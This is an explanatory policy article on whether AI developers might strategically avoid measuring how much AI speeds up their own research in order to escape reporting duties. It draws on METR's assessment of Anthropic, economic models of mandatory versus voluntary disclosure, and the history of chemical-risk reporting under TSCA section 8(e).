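# Strategic ignorance: AI developers and the choice not to measure their own research speedup

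## What a research speedup is, and how a developer can avoid knowing it

Companies that develop advanced AI models use them to help build the next ones. The models speed up research by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. A government could require the companies to report how large this speedup is.

Suppose a law requires a developer to notify a government office once AI has doubled the pace at which its models improve. One company has the payroll records, computing bills and test scores it would need to estimate this speedup, but has never done so. If the law applies only to what a company knows, this one has nothing to report. If a report would bring inspectors or delays, the company has a reason not to make the estimate. Strategic ignorance is the choice not to acquire information because having it would bring a duty, a burden or a liability.

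As of December 2026, there is no public record of an AI developer declining to measure its research speedup to avoid having to report it. The worry that one might is inferred from economic models and from industries where firms have faced similar rules.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with company researchers, officials and academics, describes two dangers that give reason for measuring a research speedup. As AI does more of the research, people inside the company understand and oversee less of it. Faster progress also leaves everyone else less time to notice what new models can do and to respond. The participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible. It could happen inside a company with few visible effects outside. Companies often use new models for their own research before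 releasing them, so a government that watches only released products would find out late.

### Three quantities that people call a speedup

A research speedup is, loosely, how much faster a developer's staff do research with AI than they would do the same work without it. People use the phrase for at least three quantities.

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. An uplift of four means the company does as well as it would without AI if every researcher thought, typed and held meetings four times as fast. (Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because research is hard to divide up.) The speedup of algorithmic research is how many times faster the company finds methods that get more capability from the same computing power. Capability acceleration is the factor by which the rate of improvement in the company's models has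 risen over an earlier baseline, including the effects of both better methods and bigger training runs.

The three can differ severalfold at the same company in the same month. Cotra (2026) gives the clearest demonstration in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment put Anthropic's capability acceleration at roughly a factor of two. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ajeya Cotra works there but had no part in the assessment. Cotra asked how large the labour uplift must be for AI alone to double capability progress.

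To double the pace of progress, researchers have to work far more than twice as fast, because their work is only one ingredient. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. They also needed uranium and plutonium, and their faster thinking would not have sped up the factories that produced them.

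In Cotra's calculation, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If progress normally comes to three points a year, two from better methods and one from more computing, doubled progress is six points. Computing still supplies one, so methods must supply five, which is 2.5 times their old contribution. If methods and computing had contributed equally to begin with, the same calculation would give a factor of three. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

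Better methods in turn come from researchers and from the computing power on which they test their ideas. Cotra combines these with a Cobb-Douglas function, the economist's standard formula for output that needs more than one input:

research speed = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

She treats the two inputs as about equally important, so a is one half. With experiment compute held fixed, research speed grows as the square root of labour. Doubling research speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

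That is the uplift needed at the moment progress doubles. Sustaining the doubled pace takes a larger uplift, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Ordinarily, growth in staff and computers makes up for this. At double the pace, the easy ideas run out sooner while hiring continues much as before, so AI has to supply an ever larger uplift to maintain the pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10 and calls the figure very uncertain. It happens to be close to the 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

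So one company's speedup can correctly be described as 2x, 2.5x or 10x, depending on which quantity is measured. A legal threshold of "a doubling" means little unless the law names the quantity that has to double.

### How much the assumptions matter

The weights in the formula are guesses. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and assumes that methods account for two thirds of progress. Doubling progress then requires an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood also finds labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. In the same calculation, the required uplift is 3.7 with a weight of 0.7 and 21 with a weight of 0.3.

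*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) places the Cobb-Douglas formula between a world where labour and computing readily replace each other and one where each is of little use without the other. Closer to the second extreme, the threshold can become unreachable. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, were 0.5 and the weights were equal, unlimited labour on a fixed stock of computers would only double algorithmic research. The worked example requires a 2.5-fold increase, so no labour uplift could double capability progress.

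Holding experiment compute fixed is also questionable, because a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Counting that extra compute separately cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 per cent to under half. If a law counts only acceleration caused by AI, how it treats the extra compute could determine whether a company has crossed the legal threshold.

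A company can therefore measure something and still not know the quantity the law covers. In April 2026 Anthropic published a staff estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, and added that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research doubted that the gain was really fourfold, but calculated that a true fourfold gain would already make progress 1.75 times as fast, which is close to a doubling. Anthropic had not published the method behind its own conversion.

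### Ways of not knowing

Some of the relevant evidence is by-product data, the records a firm must keep to run its business, such as compute use and payroll. The rest comes from deliberate measurement and exists only if the firm decides to run an experiment, survey or review. A firm can fail to learn its speedup from either kind of evidence.

- It can run no study. Toner and colleagues observe that companies often lack incentives to put serious resources into collecting this kind of information. That holds with no law in sight, so a missing study needs no sinister explanation.

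- It can set no baseline. A capability acceleration is a ratio, and the bottom half of the ratio is the pace before AI helped much. A company that never runs its older models on its current tests has no earlier pace to compare with.

- It can leave raw logs unanalysed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A line count is not a speedup. Turning it into one is not very hard, though. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, did so from outside: if researchers used to spend half their time coding, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa then listed what could pull the true figure below two, chiefly wordier code and code that hardly anyone needed, and noted that Anthropic's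 internal data could at least partly settle these points.

- It can use a weak instrument. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it judged that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. Wording alone can move the answer a long way. According to *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), asking engineers how much longer their current work would take without AI might yield anything from 3 to 20, because people drift toward tasks where AI helps most. Asking how much faster they would have to work before they would give AI up might yield 1.6.

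- It can retire a test. Tests do wear out as models approach the top score, and dropping one is then reasonable. Dropping it without a successor breaks the series.

- It can delay. By Kwa's account, code output per person at Anthropic went from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 in the next two quarters. A study that spends six months in draft would describe a company that no longer exists.

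### Ignorance, withholding, misreporting and inability

A company can have the figure and withhold it from outsiders. METR's public assessment of Anthropic omits most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic still has this evidence, and its stated reason for the redaction was that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

Misreporting is making a public statement at odds with what the company believes, and it overlaps with selective reporting. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section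 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. "Misreporting" seems too strong a word here, since the public statement matched the central estimate and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. The public version left out the company's doubt, but the company had still estimated its speedup.

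Honest attempts to measure a research speedup often fail in this field. METR had eleven weeks, internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees, yet its estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included in the comparison, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The obvious experiment is to randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI, but this has become hard to run. Kwa reports that METR could not do it because developers so strongly preferred to keep using AI.

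The distinction matters because each case needs a different remedy. Inspection can deal with withholding, and penalties for false statements can deal with misreporting. A company that can't measure its speedup needs better methods. None of these remedies addresses a company that could have produced a decent estimate and chose not to.

Outsiders, though, can't tell why a figure is missing. The best evidence of strategic ignorance would be internal records showing that someone proposed a study, what it was likely to cost, who turned it down, and whether legal exposure was among the reasons. Timing would also help, for instance if a quarterly survey stopped in the month a reporting law took effect. A developer could hardly claim that its speedup can't be measured if it measures in detail how much AI speeds up its customers, or relies on an estimate of its own speedup when deciding how many chips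 to buy. Much of this evidence would reach the public only through employees. They might not be protected if they disclosed it, because declining to run a study will usually be legal, and Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections centre on illegal conduct.

Developers also have a reason to measure their speedup, because a large one is good news for investors. Toner and colleagues expect companies to share information selectively for that reason. A developer might therefore want the number to show investors but dread other audiences seeing it.

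### Knowledge triggers and measurement mandates

How much a company gains by not measuring its research speedup depends on how the rule is worded. A knowledge trigger is a legal duty that begins only when a firm has or obtains certain information. A hypothetical rule might say, "A developer that finds that AI has doubled its rate of capability progress must notify the regulator within fifteen days." A company that never calculates the speedup can comply with this rule without notifying the regulator.

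The wording of a threshold can narrow the gap. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects a doubling plausibly due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A firm with no measurements may still have expectations, which turn up in budgets and hiring plans, though they are easier to deny than a completed study.

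A measurement mandate requires a firm to produce information by a set method, whether or not it would otherwise have done so. For example, a rule could require every developer above a given size to run its current and past models on the same tests each quarter, calculate how much faster the models are improving than in 2024, and file the result. A company that never does the calculation would be in breach, though a company could still use a weak instrument wherever the method leaves it a choice.

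Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure requirements could lock outdated indicators into law and make companies more guarded by giving their legal teams more say over what they share. That warning concerns information a company already has. If knowledge triggers the duty to disclose, lawyers have reason to step in earlier, when someone first proposes a study of the speedup.

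## The economic model: why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists have mostly studied the decision not to look by considering dangerous products. A firm can pay to find out how much harm its product does, and the law may require it to publish the result. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms test less when they have a duty to disclose, because they can no longer keep quiet about a bad result. The public then sees everything that firms know, but firms know less. People can end up better or worse off, depending on which effect is larger.

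### A firm decides whether to test

In the model, each firm sells a different product without knowing how harmful it is. The firm can buy a test that reveals the harm exactly, which costs some firms more than others. Customers can't see whether a firm has tested. They know how likely each level of harm is across products in general, and they pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. At first the model leaves out compensation, so customers bear the harm themselves.

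One of the paper's examples shows how a firm decides whether to test its product. Nine in ten customers value the product at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The harm is 4 with 80 per cent probability and 6 with 20 per cent probability, so the expected harm is 4.4. The product costs nothing to make.

Suppose the law requires firms to publish any result they have. Customers therefore conclude that a silent firm has no result, and they assume the average harm of 4.4. A firm that hasn't tested can charge 0.6 and sell to everyone. If it tests and finds a harm of 4, it can charge 1 and still sell to everyone. If it finds a harm of 6, only the customers who value the product at 7 will buy, and the firm earns 0.1 per potential customer. The firm earns 0.82 on average if it tests and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it will pay up to 0.22 for a test.

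If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds a harm of 4 still publishes the result and earns 1, but a firm that finds a harm of 6 keeps quiet. Customers know that some silent firms are hiding a bad result, but they can't tell which ones, so they raise their estimate of the harm from any silent firm to 4.67. A silent firm can then charge only 0.33. A firm that tests earns 0.87 on average and a firm that doesn't earns 0.33, so a test is now worth 0.53, more than twice as much as before.

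Testing is worth more to a firm that has no duty to disclose, for two reasons. The firm can hide a bad result, which limits the damage, and if it doesn't test, others may suspect that it did and is hiding the result. A duty to disclose reduces that suspicion by making "we have not tested" believable, so the firm is more comfortable not testing.

In general terms, let π(h) be the firm's profit when customers believe the harm is h, let s be the harm they expect from a silent firm under voluntary disclosure, and let E stand for an average over the possible harms. A test is then worth:

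under mandatory disclosure: E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

under voluntary disclosure: E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)]

The second value is always larger. The extra testing comes from firms whose testing cost lies between the two values, because firms with lower costs test under either rule and firms with higher costs test under neither.

Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that almost all firms would disclose their quality even without a law. If every firm knows its own quality, the best of the silent firms will disclose it so that buyers don't assume it is like the others, then the next best will, until only the worst is silent. The argument fails when some firms don't know their quality, because firms with bad results can pretend to be among them. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, makes the same point about sellers who cannot prove they have nothing to disclose.

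### Whether the public gains

Polinsky and Shavell measure welfare as the value customers get from the products, minus the harm and the costs of production and testing. They compare the two rules in the example above and in a second one, where harmful products are much more common. In both examples, testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

| | Mostly safer products | Mostly harmful products |
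|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm is 4 rather than 6 | 80% | 25% |
| Value of a test under mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test under voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests under mandatory disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Who tests under voluntary disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Firms with cheap tests |
| Welfare under mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
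| Welfare under voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same firms test with or without a duty to disclose, so the duty doesn't reduce what they learn. It also stops people who value a product at 5 from unknowingly buying one that does them 6 worth of harm. In the second example, the duty stops all testing. Without the duty, some firms learn that their product is one of the safer ones and advertise this, so customers who would otherwise have stayed away can buy it.

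Voluntary disclosure has only a small advantage, and only because the testing cost of 0.2 falls between 0.175 and 0.218. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition for when each rule does better. Their result proves that a duty to disclose can backfire, but it gives no reason to expect that it usually will.

Liability changes these results only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms in the model therefore take enough care to avoid paying, customers still bear the remaining harm, and the results above still hold. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they no longer mind how risky the product is, and the two disclosure rules become equivalent. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can learn from the result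 how much compensation it will owe. It sets its price accordingly, so even bad results that it never publishes affect what people buy.

### How the idea developed

An early version of the same paper (Polinsky and Shavell 2006) traces the idea to the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, who argued in 1978 that people will gather less information if the law makes them give it away. Economists then built formal models. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984), testing is free, so firms test and disclose what they find even when no law requires it. In Joseph Farrell's 1986 model, testing is costly, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and plausibly claim that it has no result. Farrell found that a duty to disclose might reduce testing but did not ask whether this would harm the public.

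Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, did ask, and came down on the side of compulsion for sellers. When sellers can hide bad news, a test is worth more to them than to society, and they test too much. Mandatory disclosure corrects this. (Buyers are different: someone who suspects that there is oil under a field may need the freedom to keep quiet about it, or nobody would go looking.)

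Shavell's later model with Polinsky is less favorable to mandatory disclosure because it changes one assumption. In the earlier model, sellers capture the whole benefit of a better-informed sale, so under mandatory disclosure they test exactly as much as they should. In the later model, firms capture only part of it. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the firm as to society. Firms then test too little, and letting them hide bad results is a crude way to encourage more testing.

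An AI developer is likely to get an even smaller share of the benefit of knowing its research speedup, because most of that benefit would go to governments and to people outside the company who need time to prepare.

### A developer deciding whether to measure

The example that follows applies this reasoning to an AI developer under a law that requires it to report a speedup above some threshold. The example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

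- q is the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that a measurement will show that it has crossed the threshold.
- L is what reporting a crossing would cost the developer, for instance through inspections or a delayed release.
- V is what the answer is worth to the developer for its own purposes.
- c is the cost of measuring.
- U is the burden that the law places on a developer that reports "not measured".

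If the developer measures, it expects to come out with V − c − qL. If it doesn't, it bears U. It therefore measures if

V − c + U > qL

If L = 100, V = 30, c = 5 and U = 0, a developer with no duty to report would measure, because the answer is worth 30 and costs 5. With the duty and q = 0.4, measuring would bring a gain of 25 but an expected loss of 40 (0.4 × 100), so the developer would not measure. It would measure if U rose above 15.

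| Chance of a crossing (q) | Gain from measuring (V − c) | Expected cost of reporting (qL) | Burden on "not measured" (U) needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 20 | None |
| 0.4 | 25 | 40 | More than 15 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 90 | More than 65 |

When U is zero, the developer measures only while it thinks the chance of a crossing is below one in four. Regulators would therefore receive many reports while AI was contributing little, but the reports would stop as a crossing became likely.

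That conclusion assumes that V stays constant, which it might not. A developer whose research is speeding up has more decisions that depend on the answer, such as how many chips to buy, and more to tell investors. At a q of 0.9, it would measure even with no burden on silence if V rose above 95. If V rises fast enough, there is no deterrent effect, but nobody knows how V and q move together at a real company.

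The cost of measurement matters little here. If c fell to zero, the developer with a q of 0.4 would still refuse, since 30 is less than 40. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms always take a free test, even under mandatory disclosure. The difference is in how outsiders treat an untested firm. Customers in that model mark down an untested product by its average harm, so the firm already loses revenue because of the risk, while the AI developer with U at zero loses nothing.

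### Making ignorance cost as much as knowledge

A regulator could set an unmeasured developer's burden according to its expected risk, as those customers do. Setting U equal to qL turns the condition into V − c + qL > qL, which reduces to V > c. The developer then measures whenever the answer is worth more to it than the measurement costs, as it would with no reporting law. In this simple setting, a duty to report discourages measurement only if the law burdens an unmeasured developer less than its expected risk warrants.

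Even with the deterrent cancelled, a developer won't measure if V is below c. An adverse presumption gives it a stronger incentive by treating a firm that has not measured as if it had found the worst result, so U equals L. Even a developer that sees no value in the answer would then pay 5 for a measurement unless it put the chance of a crossing above 95 per cent, in which case the regulator would rarely be wrong to presume one.

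The presumption penalises developers that genuinely can't produce a usable figure. A developer with a 10 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold would bear the full burden of 100, although its expected risk is only 10. This is a serious objection because research speedup is so hard to measure, and it would be a reason to let developers escape the presumption with a rough measurement made in good faith.

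Setting U at qL also has a problem, because the regulator doesn't know q. Suppose it assumes 0.4 for everyone and sets U at 40. A developer that privately puts its chance at 0.9 compares 65 with 90 and stays ignorant. The companies that remain silent are then the ones most likely to have crossed. Private knowledge of this kind also undermines Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure, which assumes that buyer and seller are equally well informed before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more about what they are selling. An AI developer surely knows more, because it watches its own staff work every day.

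A regulator can counter this by drawing an inference from silence. Suppose developers' chances of a crossing (q) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other numbers are unchanged, and the regulator starts by imposing the average burden of 50 on developers who stay silent. Every developer with a q below 0.75 will measure. The regulator can infer that the rest have an average q of 0.875 and raise their burden to 87.5. At that level even a developer certain of a crossing prefers to measure, so silence collapses as it does in Grossman's model, but through regulation.

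People can't be relied on to draw that inference unprompted. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which participants with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and their audience was too trusting when nothing was disclosed. If officials are similarly trusting, the rule itself has to specify the burden attached to an answer of "not measured".

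The developer's choice also depends on L, its loss from a reported crossing. With q at 0.9 and no burden on silence, the developer in the example would measure if L were below about 28. A report that only informs the government is therefore much less likely to discourage measurement than one that automatically halts a training run. But some crossings may warrant a halt, and making L small enough to keep every developer measuring would rule that out.

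### Letting firms measure in private

If companies test less when others can see the results, a regulator might do better not to observe them. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows when this is true. In the model, a regulator must decide whether to leave a product on the market, and the company can run free tests until a deadline. Both want a dangerous product withdrawn and a safe one kept, but the regulator demands stronger evidence of safety than the company does. A test may prove the product safe or dangerous. A long run of tests without proof counts as mild evidence of danger.

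When the regulator watches the tests, the company may stop testing early. Even if the regulator currently accepts the product, a few more inconclusive tests could lead it to withdraw the product while the company still wants to sell it. By stopping, the company also gives up the chance of finding proof of danger, which would have persuaded both of them that the product should be withdrawn.

When testing is private, the company can safely test until the deadline. If it finds proof of danger, it reveals it. Otherwise it says nothing, and the regulator leaves the product on the market. When the two sides' standards are far apart, both do better than they would if the regulator could watch the tests. When their standards are close, the company would have tested to the end even with the regulator watching, so privacy only lets it conceal mild evidence of danger, which leaves the regulator worse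 off.

One compromise is to let the regulator see the records only some of the time. The best probability of seeing them is just low enough to keep the company testing, and it falls as the disagreement grows. Herresthal also points to related research on drug trials, where stricter monitoring of firms' reports can lead some firms to stop running trials, so imperfect enforcement may be best. Randomly inspecting an AI developer's internal measurements would be a similar compromise.

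Keeping test results private helps only if the company would act against its own product when the evidence is bad enough, rather than keep selling it regardless. An AI developer would have to be willing to slow down or tighten its controls after privately finding a very large speedup. Some might, though the fear that a competitor will carry on makes this harder. Even a developer that responds well gives no warning to anyone else, and that warning is much of the reason for wanting the figure.

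### A regulator that acts only after launch

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) adds a regulator that can investigate for itself, but only once the product is on the market. Before launch, the firm divides its limited resources between building the product and investigating its harm, so investigating more lowers its chance of having a product at all. After launch, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product if there is proof of harm. Without proof, it can investigate, and it may also have the power to ban the product as a precaution.

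The model's most striking result is that a regime which leads the regulator to make efficient decisions leaves the firm with no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is smaller than the product's total benefit, it is efficient to leave an unproven product on sale, so evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is larger, the regulator should ban an unproven product. The firm could then save its product by revealing how much harm it does, but it would keep none of the profit. This is because the regulator in this model cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it will investigate hard enough only if it can collect the firm's whole profit in fines and pass the money to consumers.

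Lawmakers can give the firm a reason to investigate if they accept some bad regulatory decisions. They let the regulator ban unproven products, and cap fines so that a firm that comes forward with evidence keeps part of its profit. In one set of calculations, a product has a total benefit of 2, split equally between consumers and the firm. When the expected harm is 1.49 or less, the losses from distorting the regulator's decisions outweigh the gains, and the best regime leaves investigation to the regulator. At an expected harm of 1.65, the best regime allows precautionary bans and sets expected fines of 0.56, and the firm puts 38 per cent of its resources into investigating. If the expected harm is less than the benefit to consumers alone, no combination of these tools will get the firm to investigate.

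The precautionary ban corresponds to U in the inequality above, and the fine to L. Both models support placing a heavy burden on ignorance and a moderate one on bad news.

Competition makes each firm investigate less. In a numerical example, a firm alone in its market devotes 47.5 per cent of its resources to investigation. When two firms compete and the better-resourced product nearly always wins, each devotes nothing. When luck plays a larger part, each devotes about 30 per cent, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is higher than with a single firm. That last finding would not apply to research speedups. The firms in the model are developing the same kind of product, so what one discovers applies to both, whereas a measurement at OpenAI reveals little about the speedup at Anthropic.

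With research speedups, waiting for a launch has the further drawback that developers use new models internally first.

### Where a research speedup differs from a product risk

Chatbot customers have little reason to care how fast the developer is building its next model, so a developer that doesn't measure its research speedup doesn't lose sales the way the seller of an untested product does. Investors do care, but they reward a high figure. U is therefore zero unless a law or a regulator changes it.

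The harm from a speedup also falls on third parties, who can't protect themselves by declining to buy, and this weakens the welfare case for voluntary disclosure. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the only advantage of voluntary disclosure is that firms find and publish more good results, which lets people buy products they would otherwise have avoided. With research speedup, the public mainly needs to hear about a threshold crossing, which a developer could hide under a voluntary rule. The theory's account of incentives therefore applies to AI much better than its conclusion that the public is better off without a duty.

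Strict liability is also a weaker remedy here than in the model, where the firm compensates every victim and the disclosure rule therefore makes no difference. If faster research leaves a government too little time to prepare for a dangerous capability, a court would struggle to determine which losses the speedup caused, and the losses could exceed what any company could pay.

The model also assumes that a firm pays once and learns the harm exactly. A speedup keeps changing, and the estimate depends heavily on the method, so a developer that picks its own method can partly pick q, the chance of a crossing. In the example, a developer refuses to measure if that chance is 0.4 under the best method. If it can find a defensible method that lowers the chance to 0.2, the comparison becomes 25 against 20, and it will measure and probably have nothing to report. A burden on "not measured" could therefore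 produce many measurements that are less informative than they look.

Requiring developers to measure by a set method deals with this problem directly. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, a duty to disclose would have no drawback. But they object that regulators know too little to control testing well, and the testing rules cited in their paper are very narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but need not test for heavier riders. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is poisonous. Similarly, a law that required developers to measure labour uplift every quarter would still let them remain ignorant of their capability acceleration.

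## Chemical makers and the duty to report substantial risks

Since 1977, U.S. law has required companies to report substantial risks from chemicals once they have evidence of them. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies to any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. EPA guidance gives it 30 days.

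In the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, former agency staff trace the duty to a concern that manufacturers were slow to disclose what they knew. Their example is vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. A duty to report results addresses that problem, and companies have made more than 20,000 reports under it, but it has no effect on a company that has no results to report.

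The threshold for reporting is low. According to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers for companies, preliminary results count, and a company may not withhold an animal study because it doubts that the finding applies to people. A company must report the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, even without evidence that anyone has been exposed to the chemical. This gets warnings to the agency early, but a company deciding whether to run a test also knows there is a fair chance it will have to report the result.

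Section 8(e) covers information that a company has or has obtained, and EPA does not intend it to make companies search for more. But a company counts as knowing whatever a prudent company in its position would know, and "intentional avoidance of information" is no excuse. This standard should cover a manager who leaves a laboratory's report unopened, but it is hard to see how it could cover an experiment that nobody ran, because there would be no result to know about.

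An AI law with the same clause would probably have the same limit. It could apply to a developer that refuses to read a consultant's estimate of its research speedup, but not to one that never asks for an estimate.

### Why a chemical maker might prefer not to test

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability and reporting law together make ignorance the rational choice for many manufacturers. She first separates what science can't find out from what companies haven't tried to find out. It isn't feasible, for example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, because that would take about six million rodents. But basic testing is feasible. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had listed 33 laboratory tests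 that together give a rough idea of a chemical's dangers, and one or two of them are enough for a first screening. Yet in 1984 the Council found no toxicity data for about 80 per cent of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals then in commerce.

Suppose a solvent causes cancer in some of the workers who handle it, twenty years after they were exposed. To win damages, a worker must produce scientific evidence that the solvent can cause that kind of cancer. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research but has done none. The worker can't afford to do it, and the government tests only a few chemicals a year, so the case fails. Wagner calls this immunity for ignorance. If the manufacturer had run the study and found tumours, the worker's lawyer could have used the results in court, which Wagner calls a penalty for knowledge.

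Thorough testing does not reliably protect a company that finds a hazard. Some states excuse a manufacturer if its research was state of the art and the harm came to light only later, but others do not, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. Companies also cannot be sure how much testing will satisfy a court. New Jersey's supreme court allowed the state-of-the-art defence in a drug case and refused it a few years later in an asbestos case.

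Reporting law adds to the penalty, because a manufacturer that reports a bad result can expect a demand for more tests or long proceedings over restrictions on its product, while regulators are likely to leave alone a manufacturer that has nothing to report. Companies must also notify the EPA before they start making a new chemical and submit any safety data they have. According to Wagner, only about 17 per cent of those notices contained anything on long-term effects.

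*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) describes companies that knew they lacked evidence and did not gather it. Scientists at A.H. Robins, which sold the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, wrote memos about the missing research. One remarked that after nearly three years on the market, it was about time to collect data on how the uterus affected the device. A California court found substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test the device. Johnson & Johnson received 150 relatively serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980, but by the time of a later trial it had not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection. The government's disease control agency took three to four weeks in its second study of toxic shock syndrome to find the bacterium responsible and the connection with tampons.

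The Dalkon Shield memos show that employees pointed out the gap and the company did not fill it, which is close to the kind of record that would prove strategic ignorance at an AI developer. They are weaker evidence about reporting law, partly because both products are medical devices, which section 8(e) doesn't cover. Both products also did enough visible harm to reach a jury, so a list like this one would leave out a company that successfully stayed ignorant of a slow, diffuse harm.

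Ignorance can also hurt a company. Merrell Dow did little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, before selling it, and lost early lawsuits over birth defects partly for that reason. It would have been better off with the evidence from later research, which found that the drug caused such defects extremely rarely, if at all.

### Results that companies kept to themselves

By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding reportable studies in their files. Some had discounted serious findings by weighing them against other evidence, which section 8(e) does not allow. Companies complained that the high penalties for late reports discouraged them from going through old studies. The Act then allowed a fine of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so reporting a single study a year late could in theory cost a company about $9 million.

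The EPA responded with a one-time offer, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would search its files and submit what it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million, and the EPA would impose no further penalty for reporting those studies late. A company that submitted 167 animal studies would reach the cap and could submit more at no extra cost. The EPA also warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

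The original agreement required companies to accept that each late study was a violation. EPA dropped that condition after hearing from industry, according to its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), so companies could pay without admitting or denying a violation. EPA also gave them more time and promised a guide to what they had to report.

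The companies sent in 11,000 studies, which Wagner puts at four times the number submitted in the previous fifteen years. Not all of these studies revealed a hidden danger, since a company close to the cap had a strong incentive to include doubtful cases, and the EPA itself worried about a "data dump". Even so, the agency had evidently been seeing only a fraction of the relevant research.

These studies count against the strongest version of Wagner's argument, because companies carried them out despite the threat of lawsuits and a duty to report. One explanation is that the duty was easy to ignore. If a company can conceal a bad result, a mandatory rule works much like a voluntary one, and firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test more under a voluntary rule. Stricter enforcement might then have led companies to hand over old studies but begin fewer new ones. Checking this would require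 knowing how many studies companies began before and after 1991, which can't be determined from the number they handed over.

The complaint about penalties is better evidence of strategic ignorance. A company that doesn't search its own files has the raw data but doesn't know whether any of it is reportable. According to industry, some companies had chosen not to search because of the fines that might follow. They had an obvious interest in saying so while asking for lower fines, but many did search once the fines were reduced. An AI developer that doesn't analyse its computing records and coding logs would be in much the same position as a company that doesn't search its files.

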